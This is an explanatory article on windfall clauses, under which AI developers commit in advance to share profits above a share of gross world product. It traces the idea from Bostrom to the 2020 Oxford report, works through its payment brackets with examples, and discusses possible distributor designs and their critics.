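# Windfall clauses: advance commitments by AI developers to share extraordinary profits

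## What is a windfall clause, and where did the idea come from?

A windfall clause is an advance commitment by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and researchers at the University of Oxford developed it into a detailed contractual proposal in 2020. More recently, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were outlining ways to share their wealth with the public but had not settled how the plans would work or who would benefit.

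Suppose an AI company with modest profits signs a contract with a charity. The company promises that in any year when its profits exceed 1% of world economic output, it will pay the charity a fifth of the excess. For years it owes nothing because its profits are far below that threshold. Then its systems take over a large part of the world's office work, and it earns $1.7 trillion in a year when the world economy produces $120 trillion. The threshold that year is $1.2 trillion, so the company owes the charity a fifth of the remaining $500 billion, which is $100 billion. It keeps the other $1.6 trillion, before tax.

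The company in this story is the *signatory*. The charity is the *distributor*, which receives the money, spends it or passes it on, and can sue if the company does not pay. The *trigger* is the measurable event that starts the obligation, here a level of profit. *Gross world product*, or GWP, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The *windfall function* is the formula for calculating what a signatory owes from its profits, and "a fifth of anything above 1% of GWP" is about the simplest one possible.

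### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom was writing about how rival developers of superintelligence, meaning machine intellect far beyond the human level, might cooperate before anyone had built it. He wanted a form of cooperation that needed no formal agreement at the outset and would not speed up the technology. He suggested a moral norm, the "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

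A norm that broad doesn't specify what a business should do, and the windfall clause was one answer. Shareholders and other claimants would receive a company's profits as usual up to a very high ceiling. Bostrom suggested a trillion dollars a year. Profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, divided equally or by some other universal moral standard. He thought a country could similarly promise to share any output beyond, say, 90% of the world's total. Companies might adopt the norm voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into law and treaty.

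The idea appealed to Bostrom because the promise would cost next to nothing. Any particular company is extremely unlikely to earn a trillion dollars a year, and managers and investors do not usually plan around such remote outcomes. Humanity would still gain a kind of insurance against one company ending up with most of the proceeds of the technology. He added that the guarantee is worth something only to the extent that people can trust the commitment, and much of the later work on windfall clauses is an attempt to deal with this problem.

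The entry *Windfall Clause* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, traces the idea to a single page of *Superintelligence*. The proposal was developed little further for several years. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer by training, explained why in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). People at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, liked the idea but doubted that it was legal. Company directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and a promise to give away profits looks at first sight like a breach of it. O'Keefe took on the legal question as an intern at the institute in the summer of 2018 and concluded that directors could legally sign such a clause.

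### The 2020 report

Two publications titled *The Windfall Clause* followed. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in a few pages, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in full in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the same institute. OpenAI was among the funders, and O'Keefe had joined the company by the time the report came out, so the proposal was linked from the start to one of the companies it might bind.

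The shorter paper has the plainest definition, in which AI developers promise "ex ante" to "donate" a substantial part of any "extremely large profits" they may one day earn. *Ex ante* means that the promise takes effect before any individual firm has a serious prospect of earning such profits. *Donate* means, roughly, that somebody uses the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms the profitable AI has caused. *Extremely large profits*, or a windfall, are profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy.

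That last definition concerns where profits come from, but a contract needs something that an accountant can check. The 2020 report therefore also defines *windfall profits* as extremely high annual profits, before income tax, with 1% of GWP as an indicative threshold. A company could build transformative AI and still owe little or nothing, however much it had changed the world, because stiff competition might keep its profits far below 1% of GWP. Bostrom's trillion dollars was a little over 1% of GWP when he wrote, but a fixed dollar figure becomes easier to reach as the economy grows. O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted a test of how large a company had become relative to everyone else. They also proposed that the share a company pays should rise with its profits, whereas Bostrom would have had it hand over everything above the threshold.

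O'Keefe and colleagues define a "firm" broadly enough to include a university or even a nation, but they write almost entirely about private corporations, partly because corporations lead AI development and partly because the question of fiduciary duty arises for them. The contract is between the firm and the distributor. The ultimate intended beneficiaries, potentially everyone alive, are not parties to it.

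*The Windfall Clause* states that O'Keefe and his coauthors were "not very confident" that anyone ought to adopt the clause, all things considered. They thought it promising enough to deserve further study, and they expected public debate about it to be useful even if people ended up rejecting it. In the interview, O'Keefe declined to say that the world needs a windfall clause and called it one mechanism that might help. The report is therefore best read as a worked example offered for criticism, and a flaw in its details does not invalidate the general idea.

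### The problem it addresses

A company's income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to owners, as profit. When a machine replaces a worker, the wage stops and some of the saving becomes profit. Because a small part of the population owns most of the capital, a shift from wages to profits widens inequality even while the economy grows. Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, but people moved into new kinds of work that the machines could not do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI could do the new work too, leaving displaced workers with nothing to retrain for. They do not predict this outcome, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about AI's effect on employment. They claim only that the chance is large enough to prepare for, and that a clause costs little if this never happens.

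The proposal for a windfall clause rests not only on inequality between workers and owners but also on the expectation that a few companies will dominate. If thousands of competing companies shared the profits of automation, none would come near the clause's threshold. Software favours the largest supplier because it is expensive to develop but costs very little to supply to one more customer. AI may strengthen this effect, since a system may be able to apply what it learns in one field to another, giving a company active in many fields an advantage in each. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that this expectation could be wrong. If skills transfer poorly, each industry might have its own monopoly, with none across the economy as a whole. Competition could also push prices down, and customers would then collect much of the gain that the paper expects shareholders to receive. The case for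 a clause is strongest in a fairly narrow set of futures, which the paper describes as improbable.

Many poor countries have hoped to grow rich as others did, by offering manufacturers cheap labour, but automation removes much of the value of that offer. The countries where the leading AI companies are based can tax them, but most countries have no such company and would depend on the generosity of the few that do. O'Keefe stressed this problem most when he compared the clause with ordinary taxation. He defended wider sharing with the "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, arguing that people who did not know whether they would live in a country that industrialised early or late would probably choose a more equal division of the gains than the one that exists.

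Payments might also make the transition more stable, but only if people believe the money will come. Someone who loses a job to automation but receives a share of the proceeds has less reason to support drastic political measures, and a government that expects its citizens to benefit has less reason to obstruct the technology.

### Why the promise comes early

AI developers are also behind a partial veil of ignorance, since each hopes to win but none knows that it will. The expected cost of a promise therefore depends on how likely the developer is to have to keep it. If the company in the opening example has a one in a hundred chance of owing the $100 billion, its promise costs about $1 billion on average, and less after discounting for the long wait before payment. If the chance rises to one in two, the average cost rises to $50 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that "the clock is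 ticking", because a firm that can see a windfall coming has a strong reason to refuse.

The other reason to agree in advance is bargaining power. A company that already earned more than 1% of world output could spend enormous sums fighting any new claim on its profits, and would be negotiating with people who had begun to resent it. The paper predicts that the parties would reach better terms if they negotiated before any of them became much richer than the others.

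A later mathematical model, presented in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), partly supports the idea that early promises can last. In the model, firms competing to build transformative AI can choose to join a clause. They gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely wish to withdraw, even after learning one another's capabilities. If real companies behaved the same way, learning this information would threaten an existing clause less than one might fear. However, the firms in the model are idealised, and no real company has yet had to decide whether to honour such a promise when doing so would mean giving up hundreds of billions of dollars.

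Signing early also has drawbacks. The parties must fix terms without knowing what the economy will look like when the money falls due. If a promise is cheapest for the companies least likely to earn a windfall, those companies are the most likely to sign, and the clause would pay out nothing if none of its signatories earned one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm's willingness to sign should count as slight evidence against its prospects.

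It has also become easier since 2020 to see which companies might earn a windfall. Pollard and Grantham-Philips put Anthropic's value earlier in 2026 at close to $1 trillion. That is the value of the whole company, and a windfall would mean earning more than that in profit in a single year, so the threshold is still a long way off. But directors would now find it harder to dismiss the possibility, and by the original proposal's reasoning, that makes signing more expensive.

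### How it differs from a profit cap, a gift of shares and a windfall tax

People often use "windfall clause" loosely for any plan to share the wealth from AI. Three other arrangements get mixed up with it.

A *profit cap* limits what an investor may earn, with any excess going to another owner such as a charity. OpenAI announced one in 2019 that limited its first investors to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. The limit depends on what each investor paid, not on the size of the world economy. A cap can therefore take effect at a company whose profits are far below a windfall, if its early backers bought in cheaply. A windfall clause is instead a debt of the company itself, which reduces what is left for all its shareholders, early and late.

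With a *gift of shares*, the recipient becomes a part-owner immediately, without waiting for extraordinary profits. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, sets out Anthropic's plan to commit 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. A charity that owned 5% of the company in the opening example would have a claim on $85 billion of its $1.7 trillion profit, close to the $100 billion due under the clause. The charity would also have owned its 5% during the earlier, leaner years, but it would receive cash only from dividends or from selling shares. The two forms can be combined, and O'Keefe and his co-authors consider a clause under which a signatory issues new shares to a nonprofit once the signatory's profits or market value pass a set level. This would still be a windfall clause, because the company owes nothing until it passes that level.

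A government imposes a *windfall tax* by law on every company within its reach, including those that would never have signed a windfall clause. A legislature can introduce the tax after the profits appear or repeal it later. No private contract can override it, and O'Keefe and colleagues did not want one to. They tentatively suggested that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should be able to replace payments under the clause, but they doubted that such a tax was politically feasible. A national tax could raise the same $100 billion from the company in the example, but the money would belong to the government that collected it, and people in other countries would receive only what that government chose to send abroad.

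## How much would a signatory owe, and when?

The company in the opening example owed a fifth of everything it earned above 1% of GWP and nothing below that. The windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020 is only slightly more complicated. It works like an income tax with four brackets, with small payments starting at a tenth of the windfall threshold, and it is precise enough to apply to real profits.

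O'Keefe and his co-authors started from six requirements. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a signatory has paid what it owes (transparency). The sum should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that justify the clause (adequacy). A signatory should pay a little as it approaches a windfall, so that both sides get practice while the stakes are low (pre-windfall commitment). Earning more should always leave it better off (incentive alignment), and it should still be able to invest and to compete with rivals that have not signed (competitiveness). Some of these requirements conflict. High rates raise more money from a given profit, but they also reduce the incentive to earn it and leave less to invest.

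### The four brackets

The dollar figures below use the World Bank's estimate of $118.35 trillion for GWP in 2025 (*Gross Domestic Product for World*, FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026).

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Annual profit at 2025 GWP | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
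| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a signatory that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They chose the profit figure for ease of calculation, not as a prediction. The signatory owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

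At today's scale, a company with $2 trillion in profits would owe about $174 billion, or 8.7% of its profits. It would owe nothing on the first $118 billion, $10.65 billion on the next $1.065 trillion, and $163.3 billion on the $816.5 billion above the windfall threshold.

For any profit *P* between 1% and 10% of GWP, written *G*, the calculation is:

owed = 0.01 × (0.01*G* − 0.001*G*) + 0.2 × (*P* − 0.01*G*) = 0.2*P* − 0.00191*G*

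Because of the second term, the bill depends on the estimate of GWP, falling by $1.91 billion for every extra trillion dollars of world output. Reputable estimates of the same quantity are close together. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.18 trillion, and using that figure would raise the bill in the $2 trillion example by only about $330 million. But the same table also gives a 2025 figure of $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries than in rich ones. On that measure, the windfall threshold rises to $2.1 trillion, so the company's $2 trillion is no longer a windfall and it owes about $18 billion instead of $174 billion.

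O'Keefe and colleagues propose taking the estimate of gross world product from a designated body such as the World Bank, and they think a contract can remove enough ambiguity to make costly disputes unlikely. That seems right, provided the contract names the exact data series as well as the body. The contract would also need a rule about timing. FRED last updated the 2025 figure on 30 June 2026, so a signatory might have to pay an estimated amount first and settle the difference months later.

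### What the rates do

According to O'Keefe and his co-authors, the 1% rate roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a company with a windfall would in effect pay a second corporate income tax.

The brackets keep a company from ending up worse off because it earned more. Suppose a clause instead claimed 10% of *all* profits once they passed 1% of GWP. A company at the threshold would owe nothing, but if it earned one more dollar, it would owe $118 billion. It would be better off staying at the threshold unless it could raise its profits to about $1.3 trillion. Under the 2020 function, it would owe 20 cents on the first dollar over the threshold.

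Bostrom's version has a marginal rate of 100% above a ceiling of a trillion dollars, so a company that earned $2 trillion would owe $1 trillion, nearly six times what it would owe under the 2020 function. Its shareholders would receive the same amount whether it earned $1 trillion or $2 trillion. Once it reached the ceiling, they would have no financial reason to back new products or cut costs, and managers could spend the surplus on comfortable offices and high salaries at no expense to the owners. If the company stopped growing at the ceiling, humanity would collect nothing. It might cut its prices instead, which would benefit its customers, but the clause would not require that. To avoid this problem, O'Keefe and his co-authors give up most of the revenue Bostrom's version would raise. Under their function, a signatory keeps 80 cents of each additional dollar in the third bracket and 50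 cents in the fourth, before tax.

It is much less clear whether the remaining amount is adequate. As O'Keefe and colleagues observe, $488 billion could do a lot of good. But if a distributor divided the $174 billion in the present-day example equally among the world's roughly eight billion people, each would get about $21. That might be valuable to the very poorest, but it would hardly replace lost wages, which are one of the main problems the clause is supposed to address.

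Ordinary taxes would make it awkward to raise the rates. At the US federal rate of 21%, a signatory in the third bracket would keep about 63 cents of each further dollar of profit if it could deduct its payment from taxable profit, and 59 cents if it could not. In the top bracket it would keep about 40 cents or 29 cents. A US company can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, and a signatory would reach that limit once its profits were about 1.9% of GWP. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave taxes out of the function because of their complexity, but accept that a final version might have to allow for them. In their shorter paper, they suggest that a clause could release a company from its obligations if the clause and taxes together took more than some reasonable share.

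The function also treats each year separately, so two companies with the same total profits can owe very different amounts. At 2025 GWP, a company that earns exactly 1% of GWP two years running owes about $21 billion over the two years, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 2% in the second owes about $247 billion. The difference could matter to AI developers, since they may well spend heavily for years before they earn much. Averaging profits over several years would shrink the difference, but the distributor would then wait longer for its money.

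### How close are companies to the thresholds?

Of the companies whose 2018 profits O'Keefe and his co-authors checked, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned more than 0.1% of GWP. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%. The researchers found no company in history that had reached 1%.

The chipmaker Nvidia, whose processors run much of the world's AI, is now well past the first line. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's net income, or profit after tax, at $65.3 billion for the quarter. The clause counts profit before tax, and the nearest available measure is operating income, which excludes interest and investment gains. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026)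 puts operating income at $77.5 billion.

Four quarters like that one would bring Nvidia $310 billion in profit. The IMF projects GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026, which puts the first threshold at about $126 billion. As a signatory, Nvidia would owe 1% of the excess, or $1.8 billion, which is 0.6% of its profit. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports a newer IMF projection of just over $128 trillion, which gives the same payment after rounding. According to Xinhua, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share repurchases. At that rate, a year's payment under the clause would equal about six days of dividends and repurchases.

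The windfall threshold for 2026 is about $1.26 trillion, roughly four times Nvidia's current annualized profit. That is a large gap for a company this size, but Nvidia's operating income has more than doubled in a year, and two more doublings would nearly reach the threshold. This calculation is not a forecast. Even at its current margins, Nvidia would need revenue of about $1.9 trillion a year, and its customers would have to be able to spend that much.

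Growth this fast weakens one of the assumptions behind the function. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company was unlikely to move quickly from the first bracket to the third, so they expected a signatory to have plenty of experience with small payments before the large ones began. A company whose profits double every year would go from 0.1% of GWP to 1% in a little over three years. O'Keefe and colleagues also found it difficult to imagine any company's profits reaching 10% of GWP, since even with an unusually high profit margin of 20% it would need revenue equal to half of GWP. At Nvidia's operating margin of about 67%, revenue equal to 15% of GWP would be enough, which is still vast but much less implausible.

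Nvidia is also an awkward case because it mainly supplies other companies that develop AI. O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed the clause for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, and a campaign to sign up the developers of leading models could easily leave out their chip supplier. A developer owes nothing on revenue that it spends on chips, staff and research. If suppliers keep most of the profit from AI, clauses signed only by OpenAI, Anthropic and their direct rivals would pay out very little.

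The function counts all of a signatory's profit, whatever its source. Saudi Aramco, for example, passed the first threshold by selling oil. A conglomerate that already earned 1% of gross world product from other businesses would owe 20% of its first dollar of AI profit, while a company that worked only on AI could earn $118 billion and owe nothing. Counting all profit makes the amount owed easier to check, because nobody has to decide how much of the profit came from AI. But it also means the formula doesn't single out the gains from AI, which are the reason for having a clause.

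### What if no company ever earns a windfall?

The clause might never be triggered, but O'Keefe and his co-authors say this would not make it a failure, since they designed it for an unlikely event. They think profits large enough to trigger it are possible because AI could transform the economy more than any earlier technology, and they leave less extreme outcomes to other policies. They also hope that later versions will set thresholds that companies are neither too likely nor too unlikely to reach.

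Any signatory that earned as much as Nvidia has would already owe something, so the objection doesn't hold for the small payments. Nobody can yet say whether a company will reach the 20% rate, and competition could keep the clause's revenue low even if AI were enormously profitable.

Suppose AI profits come to 9% of GWP, or about $10.7 trillion a year. A single signatory that earned all of it would owe $1.9 trillion. If ten signatories each earned 0.9% of GWP instead, none of them would have a windfall, and together they would owe about $95 billion, a twentieth as much. Workers may have lost just as many jobs in the second case, and shareholders as a group would be just as rich.

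The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, the ten companies would together owe about $1.9 trillion, nearly as much as the single giant. But Nvidia, at its present rate of profit, would then owe about $37 billion a year instead of $1.8 billion. Directors who might readily make a promise about the distant future would instead face a large bill next year. No choice of threshold avoids this trade-off between collecting more from the ten companies and keeping near-term bills small.

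O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a clause may do some good even if no company ever pays under it, because people who know about it will have less reason to fear a future in which one company takes everything. That may be true of people who fear that particular future, but someone who expects to lose a job in an industry of ten competing AI companies would get very little reassurance from the brackets.

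### Other triggers and other ways to pay

O'Keefe and his co-authors list several alternatives to using profit as a share of GWP as the trigger and to paying in cash, but they don't settle on one. The simplest trigger is a fixed sum, like Bostrom's trillion dollars. It needs no estimate of GWP, so the parties cannot disagree about exchange rates or purchasing power. But a trillion dollars was about 0.85% of GWP in 2025, and will be about 0.63% in 2031 if the IMF's projection of $158.4 trillion is right. A contract meant to last for decades would therefore slowly become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

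A trigger could also depend on market capitalisation, the combined price of all a company's shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues found especially promising. Managers can depress reported profit in ways that shareholders may not mind, but pushing down the share price would anger them. Share prices also reflect the future profits investors expect, so the money could arrive before the worst disruption.

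With a trigger based on its value, however, a company may have to pay when it has made no profit. If a clause had required a cash payment when Anthropic's value approached $1 trillion, the company would have had to borrow the money, sell shares or cut its research. Share prices can also move in the opposite direction from profits. AiSeek reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 13% after it announced the most profitable quarter in its history. A company whose value is close to the trigger might owe money in a poor year and nothing in a record one, unless the contract used an average price over a long period.

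A company without spare cash can still pay by issuing new shares to a nonprofit. If a company has 900 million shares and issues 100 million more to the nonprofit, the nonprofit owns a tenth of the company and every existing owner's stake shrinks by a tenth. The nonprofit also keeps its claim on profits after the windfall ends. If the company earns $2 trillion one year and $500 billion the next, its payment under the 2020 function falls from $174 billion to less than $4 billion, whereas a tenth of the shares gives a claim on $200 billion and then $50 billion.

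However, little of that claim may arrive as cash. Nvidia earned $2.70 per share in the quarter to October, but its next quarterly dividend is 25 cents, according to Xinhua. Issuing the shares all at once would also recreate the problem that the brackets avoid, because the owners of a company just below the trigger would lose a tenth of it by earning one more dollar. The company could avoid this by issuing the shares in small steps. O'Keefe and his co-authors are interested in payment in shares mainly because it might help a signatory raise money from new investors.

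One suggestion is to arrange payment in shares in advance, using contingent convertible bonds. A bond is normally a loan that the borrower must repay, and a convertible bond is one that its holder can exchange for shares. The company would grant the bonds to the nonprofit at the start, but the nonprofit could exchange them only once the company earned windfall profits. The nonprofit would then already hold a security when the windfall arrived, and would not have to persuade a far richer company to create one. The bonds would have to promise a percentage of the company, or adjust for every new issue of shares, because a right to 50 million shares is worth 5% of a company with a billion shares but only 1% if the company has five billion by the time of the windfall.

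A clause could also limit the total dividends that the company may pay on any one share and send everything beyond the limit to the distributor. OpenAI's profit cap was similar. Such a limit directly addresses the inequality between a few lucky shareholders and everyone else, which a charge on the whole company does not.

O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that the limit would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend. These shareholders would have as little interest in further profit as those in Bostrom's version. The limit would also have to count share buybacks, because a company can use them instead of dividends to return money to its shareholders, as Nvidia does on a large scale.

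Finally, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company more likely to earn a windfall might reasonably commit to a smaller share of it. If a company with a 1% chance of a windfall accepted the 20% rate, a company with a 10% chance would have the same expected cost at 2%. The lower rate might persuade a leading developer to sign. But the companies most likely to owe money would then promise the smallest shares, and the parties would have to agree on each company's chance of a windfall.

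## Who would receive the money, and who would decide?

A company that owes $174 billion must owe it to a particular person or organization. Humanity as a whole can't sign a contract or hire a lawyer, so the distributor signs on its behalf. The distributor has to use the money well and take the signatory to court if it does not pay. A charity might be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. For example, one that runs excellent vaccination campaigns might be reluctant to sue the richest company in the world, especially if that company paid for the campaigns.

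O'Keefe and colleagues left much of this open. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, O'Keefe likened the scheme to a funnel, with companies committing themselves at the top and decisions about what to do with the money at the bottom. Their report was mostly about the top. It also gives four tests for a distributor and sketches three possible models, though they expected that a real distributor might combine these models or look quite different.

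### Four tests

The distributor should be effective, which means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people disagree about what counts as good, and they mention a narrower aim of repairing the harm that AI itself causes, such as unemployment. The two aims would send the money to different people, because a dollar usually does the most good for the very poor, and an accountant who has lost her job to an AI system is unlikely to be one of them. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether to divide the money by country or by person, and whether poorer countries should get more of it or get it sooner.

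The distributor should also be accountable, so that the people in charge cannot favour themselves or their own countries. Possible safeguards include written reasons for important decisions, a rule that at least two people approve each transaction, rewards for whistleblowers and outside review. The distributor should be legitimate, meaning that the people the money is for have some say in how it is used, perhaps by electing some of the decision-makers or by challenging them in court. Companies also have to find the distributor acceptable, because nobody can force them to sign. To win their support, it might publicise their generosity or give them some influence over how it spends the money.

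That last concession is hard to reconcile with accountability, since one purpose of the clause is to limit the say that powerful companies have over the windfall. Effectiveness and legitimacy can also conflict. The best opportunities for charity are mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere may object to a global fund that gives them nothing. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest guaranteeing every country a set sum each year, possibly in proportion to its population. Rich countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so if half of the $174 billion were distributed by population, they would receive roughly $15 billion. That money could have done more good elsewhere, but it may be a reasonable price for their support.

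### A fund run by experts

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would receive money from the signatory automatically and give it out as grants. Its managers, experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, would find and fund projects that improve welfare at low cost. O'Keefe and colleagues do not say who would appoint the managers, which is a large gap, because the managers would decide almost everything.

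Most of the sketch is about keeping the managers honest. Either several managers would have to approve each grant, or any one of them could veto a suspicious one. They would come from and live in different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country or the one they lived in. They might vote anonymously, so that anyone who bribed a manager could not check how that manager had voted. A ceiling on the size of a grant, or on the total going to one country, would limit how much anyone could steal. The other managers could waive the ceiling in an emergency.

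The fund could sue the company for not paying, but someone else would have to sue the fund's managers if they misused the money anyway. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can do this to a charity, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of "contract plaintiffs". The charity's charter would give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and to take them to court if they departed from its purposes.

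This is a sensible fix, but it has limits. Someone has to choose the contract plaintiff and pay its costs, and a plaintiff chosen by the managers would be of little use. The fund's purpose is also very broad, so although a court could recognise a grant to a manager's cousin as a breach, it would struggle to decide whether a dam or a vaccine did more for global welfare.

### A trust that belongs to everyone

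The Windfall Trust would give its trustees far less discretion over who benefits. Trustees hold property for the benefit of other people, and here those people would be everyone alive, or perhaps all adults, in equal shares. The trustees would decide how to invest the money and, within the trust's terms, when to pay it out.

Beneficiaries can normally sue trustees who neglect their duties, so this design gives billions of people the right to sue. Very few would use it, since a $21 share isn't worth hiring a lawyer to defend. The right would probably matter only if many people could bring a case together or a body like a contract plaintiff sued for them. O'Keefe and colleagues worry more about governments seizing the fund. They would base it in a country where that is unlikely, or set up several trusts in different countries and stop paying any that became corrupt. They postpone the questions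 of whether such a trust would count as a charity and how anyone would administer one with so many beneficiaries.

Companies might like the trust because some of the money could come back to their shareholders. Its terms could allow it to buy the signatory or the signatory's assets, perhaps with the consent of a majority of beneficiaries. The shareholders would then recover part of what the company had pledged, and everyone else would own the business. Whether this was a good deal would depend on the price, and the sellers would know far more about the business than the buyers.

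### A fund for development goals

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would receive the signatory's payments and divide them among teams called "pods", each responsible for a field such as health, the environment or infrastructure. A pod could hire researchers, collect training data, or pay for computing power and access to existing AI systems. It could also address AI's side effects, for example by paying people who had lost their jobs to do useful work that markets don't reward.

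O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dividing the seats on the oversight body among national governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. The body could create, merge or close pods but could not give money to anyone else, and the pods would choose their own projects. A contract plaintiff could sue the oversight body if it acted improperly. The world's governments have already agreed to the goals, which gives the fund a claim to legitimacy that a panel of experts lacks.

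This design also gives the signatory the most opportunities to benefit from its own gift, because it could hold a seat on the oversight body and sell AI services to the pods. The authors expected the public to dislike such sales. They suggested that the company could instead supply services free and deduct their value from its debt, provided that a pod had asked for them. They acknowledged that this is economically equivalent to selling the services. The contract would also have to specify whether to deduct the cost of the services or their selling price, which could differ greatly if, for example, computing time costs the company $1 billion to provide and sells for $3 billion.

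Others have since argued for similar uses. Francesco Fuso Nerini, a researcher at Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, wants gains from generative AI to go towards global public priorities such as climate change and poverty, according to the institute.

### How far would the money go?

The $488 billion payment in the 2020 report's example would come to about $49 per person a year, in 2010 dollars, if it were divided equally among ten billion people, roughly the population demographers expect by 2060. In 2010, $49 was less than a day's pay at the American minimum wage. If the trust saved the money and paid out only a 4% return, each person would get about $2 a year from that contribution.

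An equal dividend would be substantial only if profits were extremely large. Paying $1,000 a year to each of today's eight billion people would cost $8 trillion. Under the 2020 brackets, a single signatory would owe that much only if its annual profits reached about $23.6 trillion, a fifth of gross world product.

Targeting the poorest reduces poverty at a much lower cost than paying everyone. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. A programme with perfect knowledge of everyone's needs could do it for less than a fifth of that, but real programmes have limited information, so some of their money goes to people who don't need it. Even so, the $170 billion is only 19% of what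 a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would cost.

Extended to the whole world, the estimate is about 0.3% of global GDP, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford's business school. The $174 billion in the present-day example would cover a little over half of that. A signatory would have to earn about $2.7 trillion to owe the full amount. The same payment that gives everyone $21 could therefore greatly reduce extreme poverty for as long as the windfall lasted. But the programme would need money every year and profits may fall, so the distributor would have to build up a reserve before promising anyone a regular income.

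O'Keefe and colleagues similarly concluded, for different reasons, that a basic income could be part of a distribution plan but should not be all of it. They cited GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which rated cash transfers highly but found some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective. They added that cash does little to pay for public goods and that a universal payment is poorly targeted at the people AI has harmed.

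The argument for equal shares needs a basis other than effectiveness, such as the idea that the money already belongs to everyone. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that every person has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventions grow out of knowledge and labour from all over the world. Both work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, but write in their own names. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes the related argument that countries other than the one where an AI company has its headquarters also have a legitimate claim on its profits.

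None of this determines how large anyone's share should be. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may be owed more than others, and they count benefits that people receive indirectly, through a government or charity. Their argument from human rights is strongest for people in severe need and no longer applies once those needs are met, which favours a fund for the poorest. Their argument from shared contributions applies to nearly everyone and fits the trust better. A distributor could reasonably begin with the poorest and move towards a universal dividend if the sums became large enough.

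### Income without control

A serious objection to all three distributors is that they share out money but leave the company in charge of the AI. People might reasonably want a say over a technology powerful enough to earn 1% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues were sympathetic, but replied that who should control advanced AI is a harder question than who should benefit, and that they had mostly left the question of control aside. Even when they considered paying the distributor in shares, they specified non-voting shares. They did insist that private parties should not be the only ones deciding who receives the money.

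One can defend a claim to income without settling who controls the company, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate the two questions. But they are hard to separate in practice. Whoever runs the company decides what the AI may do, what to charge and how much to reinvest, and the last two decisions affect how much profit there is to share.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argued in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024) that a windfall clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, and that by then people with little economic power will find it hard to defend their interests. They preferred "predistribution", which means spreading the ability to profit from AI before the inequality appears. Their suggestions included pooling computing power internationally, investing in internet access and making AI systems work in more languages.

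Huang and Manning understate what the clause would pay. They say a company that earns 10% of GWP would pay about 1.81% of its profits, but the correct figure is 1.81% of GWP, or 18% of the company's profits. Their argument still holds, because a company that kept the other 82% would still be immensely powerful. But it is an argument only against relying on a windfall clause alone, and they themselves say that redistribution may be necessary and that their proposals can complement it.

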